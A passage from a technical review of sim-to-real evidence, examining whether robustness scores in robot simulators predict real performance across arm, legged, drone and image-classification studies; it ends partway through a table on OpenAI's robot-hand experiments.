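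X Square Robot's recordings show that a policy's success rate in a simulator can also be close to its real one even when it behaves differently. When the policy had to put a spoon in a bowl, it succeeded in all of the real trials and 80% of the simulated ones. But the real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while the simulated one typically needed many attempts. Being able to retry hid most of this difference in the success rates. The policy couldn't rely on retries with the glasses, because a clumsy attempt could fold their legs and leave them in a position it had never seen.

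Many disturbances leave a robot no chance to try again. A robot arm that misses a spoon can reach for it again, but a walking robot that misplaces a foot on a wet step may fall. A simulator checked only on tasks that allow retries could be much less reliable on tasks that don't.

### Why results from arms may not carry over

Only Kadian and colleagues' agents in the table learned by reinforcement learning. The others learned by imitation, mainly from recordings of real robots. A policy trained by imitation has little chance to exploit a simulator's flaws, because training never rewards it for doing so. Its usual problem is that the simulator looks unfamiliar, which tends to lower its score.

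An agent that trains for 500 million steps in a simulator can learn to exploit any flaw that increases its reward, so its simulated score may be too high, by an amount that differs from one agent to the next. Robustness benchmarks for reinforcement learning generally train and test in the same simulator, as the Habitat Challenge did. A walking policy that relied on a quirk of the simulated floor might keep using it when sensor noise was added, and so appear robust.

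The arm studies also involve tasks that don't need very accurate physics. Moving rigid objects around a table, for example, apparently doesn't depend much on exact friction. Jain and colleagues found that differences in appearance seemed to cause most of the disagreement between their simulator and the robot. When they randomly changed friction and mass by up to 20% and the arm's control settings by up to 10%, every policy did worse, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above.

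The best recent evidence on ranking comes from policies and tasks quite unlike those in most robustness benchmarks. It differs from walking and flying tasks, and from Chen and colleagues' main comparison, where nearly all the settings change the physics. It shows that a carefully matched simulator can be useful for ranking policies, but there is still much less evidence that a standard simulated walker can be.

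### Realism in training and in testing

A more realistic simulator does not always produce policies that work better on real hardware. In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022), Truong and colleagues trained navigation policies for four-legged robots, including Spot, in simulators with different levels of detail. Some calculated the forces on the moving legs, while simpler ones just moved the body where the policy directed it. Policies trained in the simpler simulators transferred better to the real robot. Those simulators had fewer inaccurate details to overfit to, and they ran much faster, so the policies could gain more experience.

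This result is about where to train a policy, and a simulator can be good for training but poor for testing. Speed matters much less in a test, which may need only a few hundred runs. A simulator that leaves out the legs and moves the body directly can also hide the difference a buyer wants to measure. For example, it may give the same score to a navigation policy whose sharp turns make a real Spot slip and to one that turns gently.

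A more realistic simulator doesn't necessarily rank policies more accurately, especially when the realism is only partial. In a comparison of three policies on the drawer tasks, Li and colleagues' simulator had a mean maximum rank violation of 0.087 with no visual matching. Adding the real background and a realistic drawer, but leaving the robot's appearance unmatched, raised it to 0.142. Matching the robot as well lowered it to 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between parts of the image disrupted the policies. Only the real trials could have revealed that partial matching made the ranking worse.

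## Whether the same disturbance does the same damage in reality

A simulator that ranks policies correctly on a dry floor can still inaccurately predict how a wet floor affects them. The most direct check is to run the same policies with and without one specific disturbance, both in the simulator and on the real machine, and compare the drops in performance. For example, a policy might succeed in 80% of dry-floor trials in both settings, but a wet floor might lower its success rate by 10 percentage points in the simulator and 40 in reality.

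Most published tests of this kind use robot arms, whose surroundings are easy to change, for example by swapping a tablecloth or moving a lamp. Pushing a walking robot with exactly 50 N, however, takes special equipment.

### Rebuilding a disturbance on a real table

Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) introduced *THE COLOSSEUM*, a set of 20 simulated arm tasks with 14 kinds of disturbance, including changes to color, lighting, camera position, friction and mass. They then used 3D-printed objects to rebuild four of the tasks for a real arm, including pushing a block onto a target and scooping up a cube with a spatula. To reproduce the disturbances, they printed the objects in other sizes, colors and textures, changed the table mat and the wallpaper, moved the camera, and lit the scene with a colored spotlight.

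The average R² between simulated and real success rates was 0.614. R² is the square of the Pearson correlation, so this corresponds to an r of roughly 0.78. Agreement varied with the disturbance:

- It was strong, with an R² between 0.74 and 0.94, for seven disturbances: the color of the table, the background, the color of the light, unrelated objects on the table, and the color, texture and size of the object that receives the one being moved (such as a peg).
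- It was moderate, between 0.46 and 0.52, for the color of the handled object, the texture of the table and the position of the camera.

Pumacay and colleagues do not place the size or texture of the handled object in either group. They also describe no real-world test of altered friction or mass, the two disturbances on their list that most resemble those in robust reinforcement learning benchmarks.

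R² is also a poor measure of damage. Each data point is the success rate on one task in one run, and pooling tasks can inflate a correlation, as it did in some of the ranking studies. Suppose four tasks have undisturbed success rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in both the simulator and reality. If a red lamp halves all four rates in reality but changes nothing in the simulator, the pairs of disturbed scores still lie on a straight line, and R² is 1.

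The scores themselves are more informative. Without disturbances, the simulated and real success rates differed by about 7 points. They differed by less than 5 points under each of five disturbances: changes to the handled object's texture, the light's color, the table's color, and the table's texture, and the presence of unrelated objects. The drop in success rate caused by each disturbance therefore differed by less than 12 points between the simulator and reality. That is fairly good agreement, but the two settings tested different policies. Pumacay and colleagues trained one model on simulated demonstrations for the simulator and another, of the same design, on real demonstrations for the robot. A difference between their scores could come from the training as easily as from the simulator.

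They also checked whether staged disturbances resemble ordinary clutter. They combined several of their disturbances on the real robot and compared the results with those from a workbench, a dining table and a study table, where similar changes occurred naturally. They report R² values of 0.75, 0.01 and 0.83 respectively, and treat the first and last as strong agreement. But squaring a correlation removes its sign, and the correlations calculated from the published success rates are all negative, at −0.87, −0.10 and −0.91. The calculation also pairs trials from the two setups by their order, although nothing connects the trials in each pair.

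On average, the arm succeeded in 24%, 64% and 36% of attempts under the staged disturbances, and in 12%, 46% and 20% in the corresponding natural scenes. With 50 attempts in each setup, no single difference is conclusive, but the arm succeeded less often in the natural scene in all three comparisons.

In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) ran the same three policies in simulation and on a real robot arm. They first adjusted the friction and inertia of the simulated arm's joints until it closely retraced three recorded movements of a real one. They then built a simulated copy of a workspace in their laboratory and tested the policies on seven tasks, in nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials. Their score measures how far a policy gets through a task. When the task is to pick up an object, reaching, grasping and lifting it each earn a third of the points.

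The comparison covered five of the benchmark's 15 disturbances. All five change what the camera sees or how the arm has to move. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly under each one, and the scores themselves were also close. This closeness is better evidence about damage than a high R², because if the simulated score is close to the real one both with and without a disturbance, the simulated drop in score is also close to the real drop.

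The comparison has gaps, however. Sedlacek and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but these only rule out that simulated and real scores are unrelated. One of the three policies was much weaker than the others in the wider simulated benchmark, which can make a high correlation easier to get. The real trials also didn't include reworded instructions, which were surprisingly damaging in the simulator.

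### Three simulators and five policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares REALM with two other simulated benchmarks, SIMPLER and VLA-Arena. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The study tested five VLA models on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. Three of the models were from the π family (including π0.5), and two were versions of NVIDIA's GR00T.

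The team applied four types of disturbance. Vision disturbances change the lighting or blur the image, layout disturbances move objects, and language disturbances reword the instruction. "Behavior" disturbances give the arm an unfamiliar object to handle. For each type, the team ranked the five policies by success rate in each simulator and on the real robot, then calculated the rank correlation:

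| | Vision | Layout | Language | Behavior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 |

VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking perfectly when the instruction changed, but its ranking under vision disturbances had no correlation with the real one. Its average of 0.575 across the four disturbance types therefore understates its reliability for instruction changes and overstates it for vision disturbances. REALM was more consistent and had the best average, but its lead over VLA-Arena comes entirely from vision. Over the other three types, VLA-Arena averages 0.77 and REALM 0.73.

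As in the smaller ranking studies, some of this agreement may be chance. Five policies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with the real order, so a simulator that ranked policies at random would reach 0.7 on a given type of disturbance about 12% of the time. An average of 0.7 over four types would be less likely to happen by chance if the four were independent, but they all involve the same five policies, and a generally good policy tends to rank high on each.

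REALM's rankings suggest that the policies' general ability explains most of its success. On the real robot, the order of the policies was different for every type of disturbance, but REALM put them in the same order under vision, language and behavior disturbances, and swapped only one pair of neighbors under layout disturbances. Using the order from the first three types for all four would have given an average correlation of 0.65, close to the actual 0.70. So REALM seems to have identified which policies were better overall, but its separate disturbance tests added very little.

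Some of that real variation may be chance. The team ran five real trials for each combination of policy, task and disturbance type, or about 45 per policy and type over the nine tasks. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for one policy and 10 for the difference between two. If one policy is truly 5 points better than another, the real trials would still rank it lower nearly a third of the time, and even a perfect simulator would then appear to be wrong.

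### Which disturbance hurts most

The study also tested whether each simulator identifies the disturbances to which a policy is most vulnerable. Let S be a policy's success rate under one type of disturbance, and let S_max and S_min be its highest and lowest success rates across all the types. Its normalized sensitivity to that type is

I = (S_max − S) / (S_max − S_min)

The least harmful type always scores 0 and the most harmful always scores 1. Together, the values form the policy's sensitivity profile. Suppose a policy has these success rates:

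| | Vision | Layout | Language | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Simulator | 90% | 80% | 85% | 70% |

For layout on the real robot, I is (60 − 40)/(60 − 20), or 0.5. In the simulator it is (90 − 80)/(90 − 70), which is also 0.5. The full profile is 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 1 in both settings. By this measure, the policy's weaknesses in the simulator match those in reality perfectly, even though the gap between the mildest and harshest disturbance is 20 points in the simulator and 40 in reality. The formula also leaves out the undisturbed success rate, so a score of 0 doesn't mean a disturbance is harmless.

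The profiles below are averaged over the five policies. SIMPLER's values are not directly comparable with the others because SIMPLER has no behavior disturbance, and the scale depends on which disturbance types are included.

| | Vision | Layout | Language | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
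| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

On the real robot, unfamiliar objects were the most harmful disturbance for all five policies. REALM reproduced this, but in VLA-Arena moving the objects did the most harm and unfamiliar objects did much less. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might spend months making a policy cope with new positions when new objects were the greater problem. A simulator can still rank policies well under a disturbance whose severity it gets wrong. VLA-Arena ranked the policies fairly well under layout disturbances, with a correlation of 0.8.

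REALM's match is less impressive than it looks, because two of the four values in every profile are 0 and 1. A simulator with vision as the mildest type, behavior as the harshest, and the other two set to 0.5 would have a correlation of 0.91 with the real averages. The study argues that simulators with more realistic profiles also rank policies better, but three simulators are too few to establish a trend.

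The simulators also may not all have applied the same disturbances. Each used its own set of unfamiliar objects, and REALM's original layout test moved only the surrounding items. The team changed it to move the object that the arm has to handle, which is much harder. Such details can change the amount of damage without changing the ranking of the policies. When the team replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog, the policies' success rates without disturbances changed but their order did not.

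### Adjusting the policies to the simulator

Like Jain and colleagues, the team also trained the policies briefly on simulated demonstrations, a few for each task in REALM, and then repeated the simulated tests. The average rank correlation with the real results rose from 0.700 to 0.875. The average error in the sensitivity profiles fell from 0.110 to 0.041, so the simulator also became better at showing which disturbances hurt most.

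Here too, more training didn't always help. Of the amounts the team tried, ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement. With 20, the rankings were still reasonable, but the sensitivity profiles matched reality less well than with no extra training. The team thinks the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks. A policy that has memorized where to move can ignore the instruction, so rewording it appears harmless.

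The improvement may be partly due to selection, as it was when Kadian and colleagues tuned their navigation simulator. The team found the best amount of training by comparing the results with real trials, then measured the improvement against the same trials. A user with a new robot would have no such trials and could easily choose an amount that made the profiles worse.

### Pushes, noise and delays in reward-trained controllers

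These robot-arm studies again use policies trained by imitation, and their disturbances are mostly visual, spatial or verbal. There is much less real-world evidence on how forces, sensor noise, delays and altered physics affect controllers trained with rewards, and most of it comes from tests that differ in some important way between the simulator and the real machine.

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, came close to a paired test with the Unitree G1 humanoid. They ran five versions of a walking policy, saved at different points in training, on the real robot as it walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulator applied forces of up to 20 N to the robot's ankles and feet instead of including these objects.

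The simulator ranked the five policies exactly as the real trials did when the score combined posture, joint movement and staying upright. A perfect match would happen by chance 1 time in 120, so this result deserves some weight. But when the score counted only how upright and steady the torso was, the rank correlation between simulation and reality was −0.3. A simulation with no pushes also gave −0.3, so the artificial disturbance did not improve the match on that measure. A buyer who worries about falls would probably care more about this second score.

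Khor and Weng found that the simulated pushes also drove the robot's joints through a wider and more irregular range of positions than the real obstacles did. A robot on foam keeps a fairly regular stride, whereas random pushes interrupt it. The simulated forces may have had a plausible size but the wrong pattern, which is the same problem that separated controllers A and B in the earlier example.

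Khor and Weng improved the poor correlation without new simulations. For each policy, they recalculated the average score, giving more weight, up to a fixed limit, to the worst moments in the simulated data. This raised the correlation from −0.3 to as much as 0.9, but the result depended on the limit, and they give no firm rule for choosing it before the real results are known.

*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics competition that provides a broader test of simulated robustness. Competitors had to make a double pendulum, a two-part arm that hangs down, swing up and balance. The main motor is at the elbow in one version, the acrobot, and at the shoulder in the other, the pendubot. All four finalists used reinforcement learning.

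The simulated robustness score is the share of tests in which the controller still completes the swing-up, averaged over six types of test: errors in the model of the arm, noise in the speed readings, noise in the motor's torque, a slow motor response, delayed measurements and random pushes. On the real arm, each controller had ten trials, during which the motors added random pushes at unpredictable times.

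| Controller | Acrobot, simulated robustness | Acrobot, real successes | Pendubot, simulated robustness | Pendubot, real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.77 | 7 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.91 | 10 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.61 | 10 of 10 |

On the acrobot, the controller that scored by far the lowest in simulation was the only one that succeeded every time in reality. The rank correlation between simulated robustness and real successes is −0.4 for the acrobot and close to zero for the pendubot.

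The controllers changed between the two phases, so the contest is weak evidence about whether the simulated robustness score would have predicted the results of unaltered controllers. MC-PILCO's team retrained it on data from the real arm, so the controller that scored 0.24 was not the one that won. The other teams could adjust their controllers to the arm at the conference, but EvolSAC's team couldn't attend and didn't adjust its own. The contest is still good evidence that experience with the real machine can matter more than a high simulated score. Entrants in the competition's fourth edition now develop their controllers directly on a real pendulum that they operate remotely, according to *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming with Structure-Exploiting ADMM* (2026).

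### Wind and loads on small drones

Drone researchers often test a controller against wind or extra weight both in simulation and on a real drone, but they seldom match the two tests closely enough to compare the damage. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor* (2023), the simulated wind had a range of set strengths, while somebody applied the force to the real drone by hand. The walking robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) recovered from three real kicks, but the team could estimate their force only roughly, from the robot's change in speed. The drone policy in *RAPTOR* (2025) coped with real outdoor gusts of up to 10 m/s and with blows from a tool, but there is no obvious way to set an equivalent blow in a simulator.

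The disturbance can differ between simulation and reality even when a team uses the same procedure in both. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), the simulated wind was a constant, uniform force. The real wind came from a fan, and its force was less steady and varied with the drone's position and movement. The policy, which keeps learning in flight, still adapted to the real wind within two or three updates. This suggests that a simple simulated force can be adequate for testing whether a controller adapts at all, even if not for predicting its exact error.

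The controller can also differ between simulation and reality. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) reports position errors in real flight for seven controllers or variants under three disturbances: airflow near the ground, changing wind, and a hanging load of a fifth of the drone's weight. The proposed method was the most accurate under all three. The errors of its variants differed less than in simulation, but the team had made the real controllers adapt more cautiously because the data was noisy, so the smaller gaps don't show that the simulator exaggerated the damage.

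In other cases, simulation and reality disagree for reasons that have little to do with the disturbance under test. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that learned to right itself after a fall. It was evaluated with nearly the same measures in simulation and reality, including real tests with wind and added weight. The largest discrepancy was in how far the drone drifted, which the team attributed mainly to its optical-flow sensor. This sensor estimates movement from the passing ground and can be very unreliable in some real conditions.

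*Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the most encouraging drone result. A network trained in simulation estimates the disturbances acting on a small drone, and the difference between its simulated predictions and real behavior roughly followed a straight line. A few real measurements are enough to fit such a line and correct the predictions. The result covers only one kind of drone, and it concerns estimates of disturbances, not the harm they do. If damage followed the same rule, simulated scores would need only a simple correction, and a larger simulated loss would always mean a larger real one.

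Simulated and real tests may also agree more easily when a machine's physical limits decide the outcome. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* compares policies trained in five kinds of simulated wind, from still air to a detailed simulation of the lower atmosphere, at speeds of up to 12 m/s. The corrective force the drone could produce limited robustness more than the realism of the wind did. A motor that is too weak for a gust in a simulator is likely to be too weak for the same gust outdoors, provided the simulator models its thrust correctly. But the comparison took place entirely in simulation, so it can't confirm that real wind would do the same damage.

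### Disturbances that software can copy exactly

Forces are hard to reproduce because somebody has to apply them physically. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to make a four-legged robot fall by falsifying its tilt readings, giving it awkward steering commands and pushing it. They left out the pushes when testing the attacks on the real robot because they could control forces only in the simulator.

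False readings, altered commands and delays don't have this problem, because software can impose them on a real robot too. An experimenter can match their severity and timing exactly, so any difference in damage has to come from the rest of the system.

Simulated results for such a comparison already exist. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) tested four reinforcement learning methods on a cart that balances a pole. They added random noise, sudden steps, short pulses and repeating waves to the observations, the commands and the forces on the pole. The controllers coped best with disturbed commands, and the two methods designed for robustness did about as well as the two ordinary ones. Short pulses in the observations did little harm even when very large, but repeating waves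 there quickly made every controller fail. There seem to be no published matching results from a real cart and pole, or from a process plant such as a chemical reactor.

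## Whether robustness carries over to disturbances nobody programmed

A paired test can only cover a disturbance that somebody has thought of. The customer with the greasy floor may have packing film on it next month, and no benchmark includes packing film. Anyone who uses simulated disturbances as a general proxy therefore also assumes that a policy that copes with the listed disturbances will cope with unlisted ones. Researchers can check part of this assumption in simulation by comparing how the same policies perform under different kinds of programmed disturbance.

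### From one simulated disturbance to another

In the cart-and-pole tests by Glossop and colleagues, the ranking of the four methods changed with the type of disturbance, even when every disturbance altered the commands. RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries, had the highest return under random noise, although the differences were small. With short pulses, RAP failed at smaller pulses than the other three methods did. Against a sudden, lasting offset, PPO kept almost its full return up to 5 newtons. SAC did slightly better than PPO against small offsets, but its return collapsed at larger ones.

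Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO and RAP with random noise of various strengths and tested them with the same kind of noise. Policies trained with little or no noise nearly always did better, even in noisy tests. Adding noise to the observations during training reduced the return to almost nothing, and training PPO for twice as long didn't help. If training with noise doesn't reliably prepare a policy for that same noise, it may help even less with a different kind of disturbance. But a cart and pole is a very simple machine, and this kind of training has helped much more on some others.

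Chen and colleagues compared the disturbance each method was designed to resist with the disturbances it handled best, and found only a partial match. On the one-legged hopper, SAC with domain randomization came first under altered physics, its intended target, but also under delayed commands, which it had never trained with. ATLA-SA, which trains against a program that falsifies its observations, came first under both false observations and altered commands. RARL, whose adversary pushes the robot, was also designed to resist altered physics but did not come first under it.

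These results partly support the proxy, since each leading method also won under a disturbance that its designers hadn't targeted, although ATLA-SA's longer training may have contributed to its second win. But nobody could have predicted these extra wins from the methods' descriptions.

A small made-up example shows why robustness to one disturbance can even come at the expense of robustness to another. Let x be an error that stays as it is unless a controller corrects it, and let w be a steady push:

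x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) + w

The strong controller corrects the whole error at each step (k = 1), and the gentle one corrects a quarter of it (k = 0.25). Under a steady push w, the error settles at x = w/k, where the correction equals the push. That is w for the strong controller and 4w for the gentle one. The strong controller would rank first on a benchmark made of steady pushes, and larger pushes would widen its lead.

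Without the push, but with each correction delayed by one step, the error follows x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1). If the error has been 1 for two steps, the strong controller makes it repeat the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever, because each correction arrives after the error has changed. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow by about 15% per step. The gentle controller brings the error to zero in both cases.

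A short delay can greatly affect a machine that has to balance. Chen and colleagues' hopper lost about two thirds of its score when its commands arrived one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) late. For a simulated arm that pushes an object, the corresponding weak point was a moved goal, which lowered the score by about a quarter. Altered physics lowered both machines' scores the most.

Both of the hopper's policies fell below half their normal score in the combined test, even though most of its ranges were mild. Masses stayed within about 20% of normal and motor strength within 16%. A buyer couldn't have worked out the combined loss from the losses under each disturbance alone. Suppose a robot fails in 20% of runs under each of three disturbances. When all three act together, it may still succeed in 80% of runs if the same runs fail each time, but in only 40% if different runs fail.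 If each disturbance uses up part of the same safety margin, the robot may never succeed.

A single robustness score hides these differences because it depends on how many tests of each kind the benchmark contains. In the main comparison by Chen and colleagues, almost every setting changes the physics and none adds a delay, so a policy like the strong controller could rank first. Something similar happened with their simulated humanoid, where only one of the five conditions in the performance score is a delay. The two highest-scoring policies stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the runs with delayed commands.

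### Photographs with and without artificial damage

Robotics has few experiments in which many policies meet both programmed and unprogrammed disturbances. Image classification has had comparable experiments for years, because it is easy to test a program that labels photographs on new ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. All the models classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 86 were built or trained to be robust.

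Some of the test conditions were synthetic, meaning that the team altered existing photographs with noise, blur, artificial fog or a small change calculated to fool the model. Others were natural and used unedited photographs from another source. Researchers built one natural test, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure that had produced the original ImageNet test set. Models do worse on the new photographs, though nobody set out to make them harder.

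Comparing accuracy on the new photographs would mix up robustness with general skill, since a better model usually does better on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy, using a curve fitted to models without special robustness training. If models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on the shifted one, a model that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

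Robustness to synthetic changes barely predicted robustness to the new photographs. Among the models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 with effective robustness to the calculated attacks. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. Standard accuracy was a far better guide, predicting ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly for the ordinary models. REALM's rankings of robot-arm policies also seemed to reflect mostly general ability.

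The correlation is low partly because there was little robustness to predict. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only about 2 points, and noise can easily hide small differences. But the team reached similar conclusions on the other natural tests.

Models trained against calculated attacks were unusually steady across neighbouring video frames, with an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos. Yet on the same videos, versions of one standard model with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the version without it. Their accuracy fell less because it was lower to begin with. In control, a walking policy that barely moves may likewise look robust because it has little performance to lose.

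Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) are more hopeful in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They cite earlier evidence that robustness to synthetic blur is highly predictive of robustness to real blur, so a close imitation of a specific disturbance can stand in for the real one. They then ask whether better-chosen corruptions could also predict robustness to natural changes in general.

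They started with 40 corruptions and measured how well training on one protected a model against another. They grouped corruptions that protected against each other, which gave six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and color distortions. They then built thousands of small benchmarks from these categories and compared how much accuracy 21 models lost on them with how much the same models lost on five natural tests.

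| Benchmark | Corruptions | Average correlation with natural tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three from each of two categories | 6 | 0.67 |
| One from each of six categories | 6 | 0.72 |
| Two from each of six categories | 12 | 0.74 |
| Three from each of six categories | 18 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C, an existing benchmark | 15 | 0.70 |

For a fixed number of corruptions, covering more categories helped, and so did spreading the corruptions evenly across them. With twelve corruptions from six categories, the average correlation fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.68 when some categories were overrepresented. This is mild evidence against benchmarks that concentrate on one kind of disturbance.

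The improvement over ImageNet-C is small, however, and it reverses on ImageNetV2, where ImageNet-C had a correlation of 0.86 and the balanced sets 0.79. Both figures are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same natural test, probably mainly because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for better models whatever its cause. They checked that the models' standard accuracies were comparable, but they did not subtract the loss that each model's accuracy would predict. The higher correlations are useful for choosing the best model, but testing whether robustness training has added anything requires subtracting that predicted loss.

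### What feedback changes

A robot that misjudges one step starts the next from a worse position, so small differences can grow, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Suppose a robot's policy makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of steps. It survives a 1,000-step run 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If mud doubles the rate to 0.2%, it survives only 14% of the time. Doubling a classifier's error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would only lower its accuracy from 99.9% to 99.8%.

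Most mistakes aren't fatal, though, and feedback also lets a controller correct them. A shove and a patch of ice are different causes, but if both leave a robot leaning five degrees to the left on firm ground, the same recovery works for both. A policy that has practised recovering from random shoves may therefore cope with many brief disturbances that nobody programmed. This is a good argument for using a general proxy, and it has no counterpart in image recognition.

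The argument is weaker for disturbances that last. In deep mud, the leg that should catch the robot sinks too, and the practised recovery may fail. Similarly, Glossop and colleagues' controllers tolerated two-step pulses in their observations but not waves that continued throughout the run. Only experiments can settle how far practice on simple disturbances helps with lasting, complicated ones, and some of the best have used legged robots.

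### Mud, snow and a rubber glove

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. In simulation, the robot walked only on rigid ground, such as hills and steps, with varied friction and external forces. One policy learned from reward with perfect knowledge of the terrain. A second policy learned to imitate the first using only the robot's joint and motion sensors, and the team ran it on the real robot without further adjustment.

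The real robot then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation, rubble and running water, none of which was in the simulator. The learned controller never fell or needed a reset in the team's forest experiments, while the conventional controller they used before failed frequently. The robot's speed still varied with the terrain, averaging 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.25 m/s in vegetation. In an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, the controller drove two robots in four 60-minute missions without a failure.

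That demonstration is strong but short. Even if both robots walked the whole time, the calculation used for Boston Dynamics' fleet shows that eight hours without a failure is compatible with an average of one failure every 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The team also ran more controlled tests indoors, with ten trials for each step height. They also tested the robot with a 10 kg load (22.7% of its weight), which the simulator had never included. With the load, the robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm using the learned controller, but couldn't climb any using the conventional one. On a wet whiteboard, it fell with the conventional controller and kept walking with the learned one.

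The robot's response to a trapped foot fits the argument about shared recoveries. On flat ground, it lifted its front feet about 13 cm. When a foot caught on a 16.8 cm step, the controller detected this from the motion of the joints and lifted the foot up to 22.5 cm on the next swing. It also reacted when an obstacle struck the middle of the shin. This reflex developed in training without being programmed. A response learned on rigid steps could plausibly also help with roots and rubble.

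These results don't show how much artificial disturbances contributed to the robot's performance. Lee and colleagues say that randomized physics and realistic motor models were not enough on rough terrain. They also needed a policy with a memory of recent sensor readings, the better-informed teacher, and terrain that became harder as the robot improved. The conventional controller differed in all these ways at once. More practice with pushes also wouldn't make up for the lack of cameras in the robot's control loop. Lee and colleagues note that the robot would walk off a cliff if told to.

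*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy that a team at OpenAI trained to turn a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand, using simulations whose physics varied over automatically widening ranges. The team then put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several moves under each condition, but the team didn't count successes or failures, so the loss in performance is unknown.

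Solving a fully scrambled cube took 43 moves in a row without a drop. In the ordinary trials, which do have counts, the best policy managed this 2 times out of 10 and completed at least half of the sequence 6 times out of 10. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported how far each face had turned. When the policy relied on cameras alone, it completed the sequence in none of its 10 trials.

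Simulated experiments suggest that the hand adapted to unfamiliar conditions during a run. The policy had a memory, and it flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice than at the start. When the team disabled a random joint partway through, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. A separate program could predict the cube's size from the policy's memory with over 80% accuracy after a few seconds, but did no better than guessing at the start of a run. The policy was apparently inferring which of its many simulated worlds it was in. This would help with a rubber glove if the glove resembles some mixture of friction and finger size from training, but probably not otherwise.

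The team did measure the effect of one unplanned disturbance to the hand. A policy from an earlier project had averaged 18.8 successful rotations of a block before dropping it or getting stuck. The team then modified the hand, for example by extending the rubber on its fingertips and rerouting its cables. The same policy averaged 4.0 rotations over ten trials on the modified hand, even though it had trained with randomized physics.

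### Helping a policy and predicting its results

The mud and glove examples are mainly evidence about whether training with artificial disturbances makes a policy work better on hardware. Benchmarks rely on a different assumption, that policies scoring higher under artificial disturbances also do better on hardware. Training with disturbances could be well worth doing even if that assumption is false. For example, it might add 30 points to every policy's success rate on the real robot, yet the simulated scores may still fail to show which policy will work best.

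Akkaya and colleagues found a clear benefit from randomizing training images. They trained a program on simulated camera images to estimate the cube's position and orientation. Without randomization, its average error in orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, about as bad as random guessing. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5 degrees in simulation but fell to 7.8 degrees on real images. However, this program learned from labelled examples rather than from reward.

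The team's experiments with the block come unusually close to testing both claims for reward-trained policies. The team scored seven policies in a simulator with randomized physics and then on the real hand. The score is the average number of successful rotations in a row, up to 50.

| Ranges of physics in training | Randomized simulator, 500 runs | Real hand, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen manually, policy from the earlier project | 33.8 | 4.0 |
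| Chosen manually, new policy | 42.5 | 2.7 |
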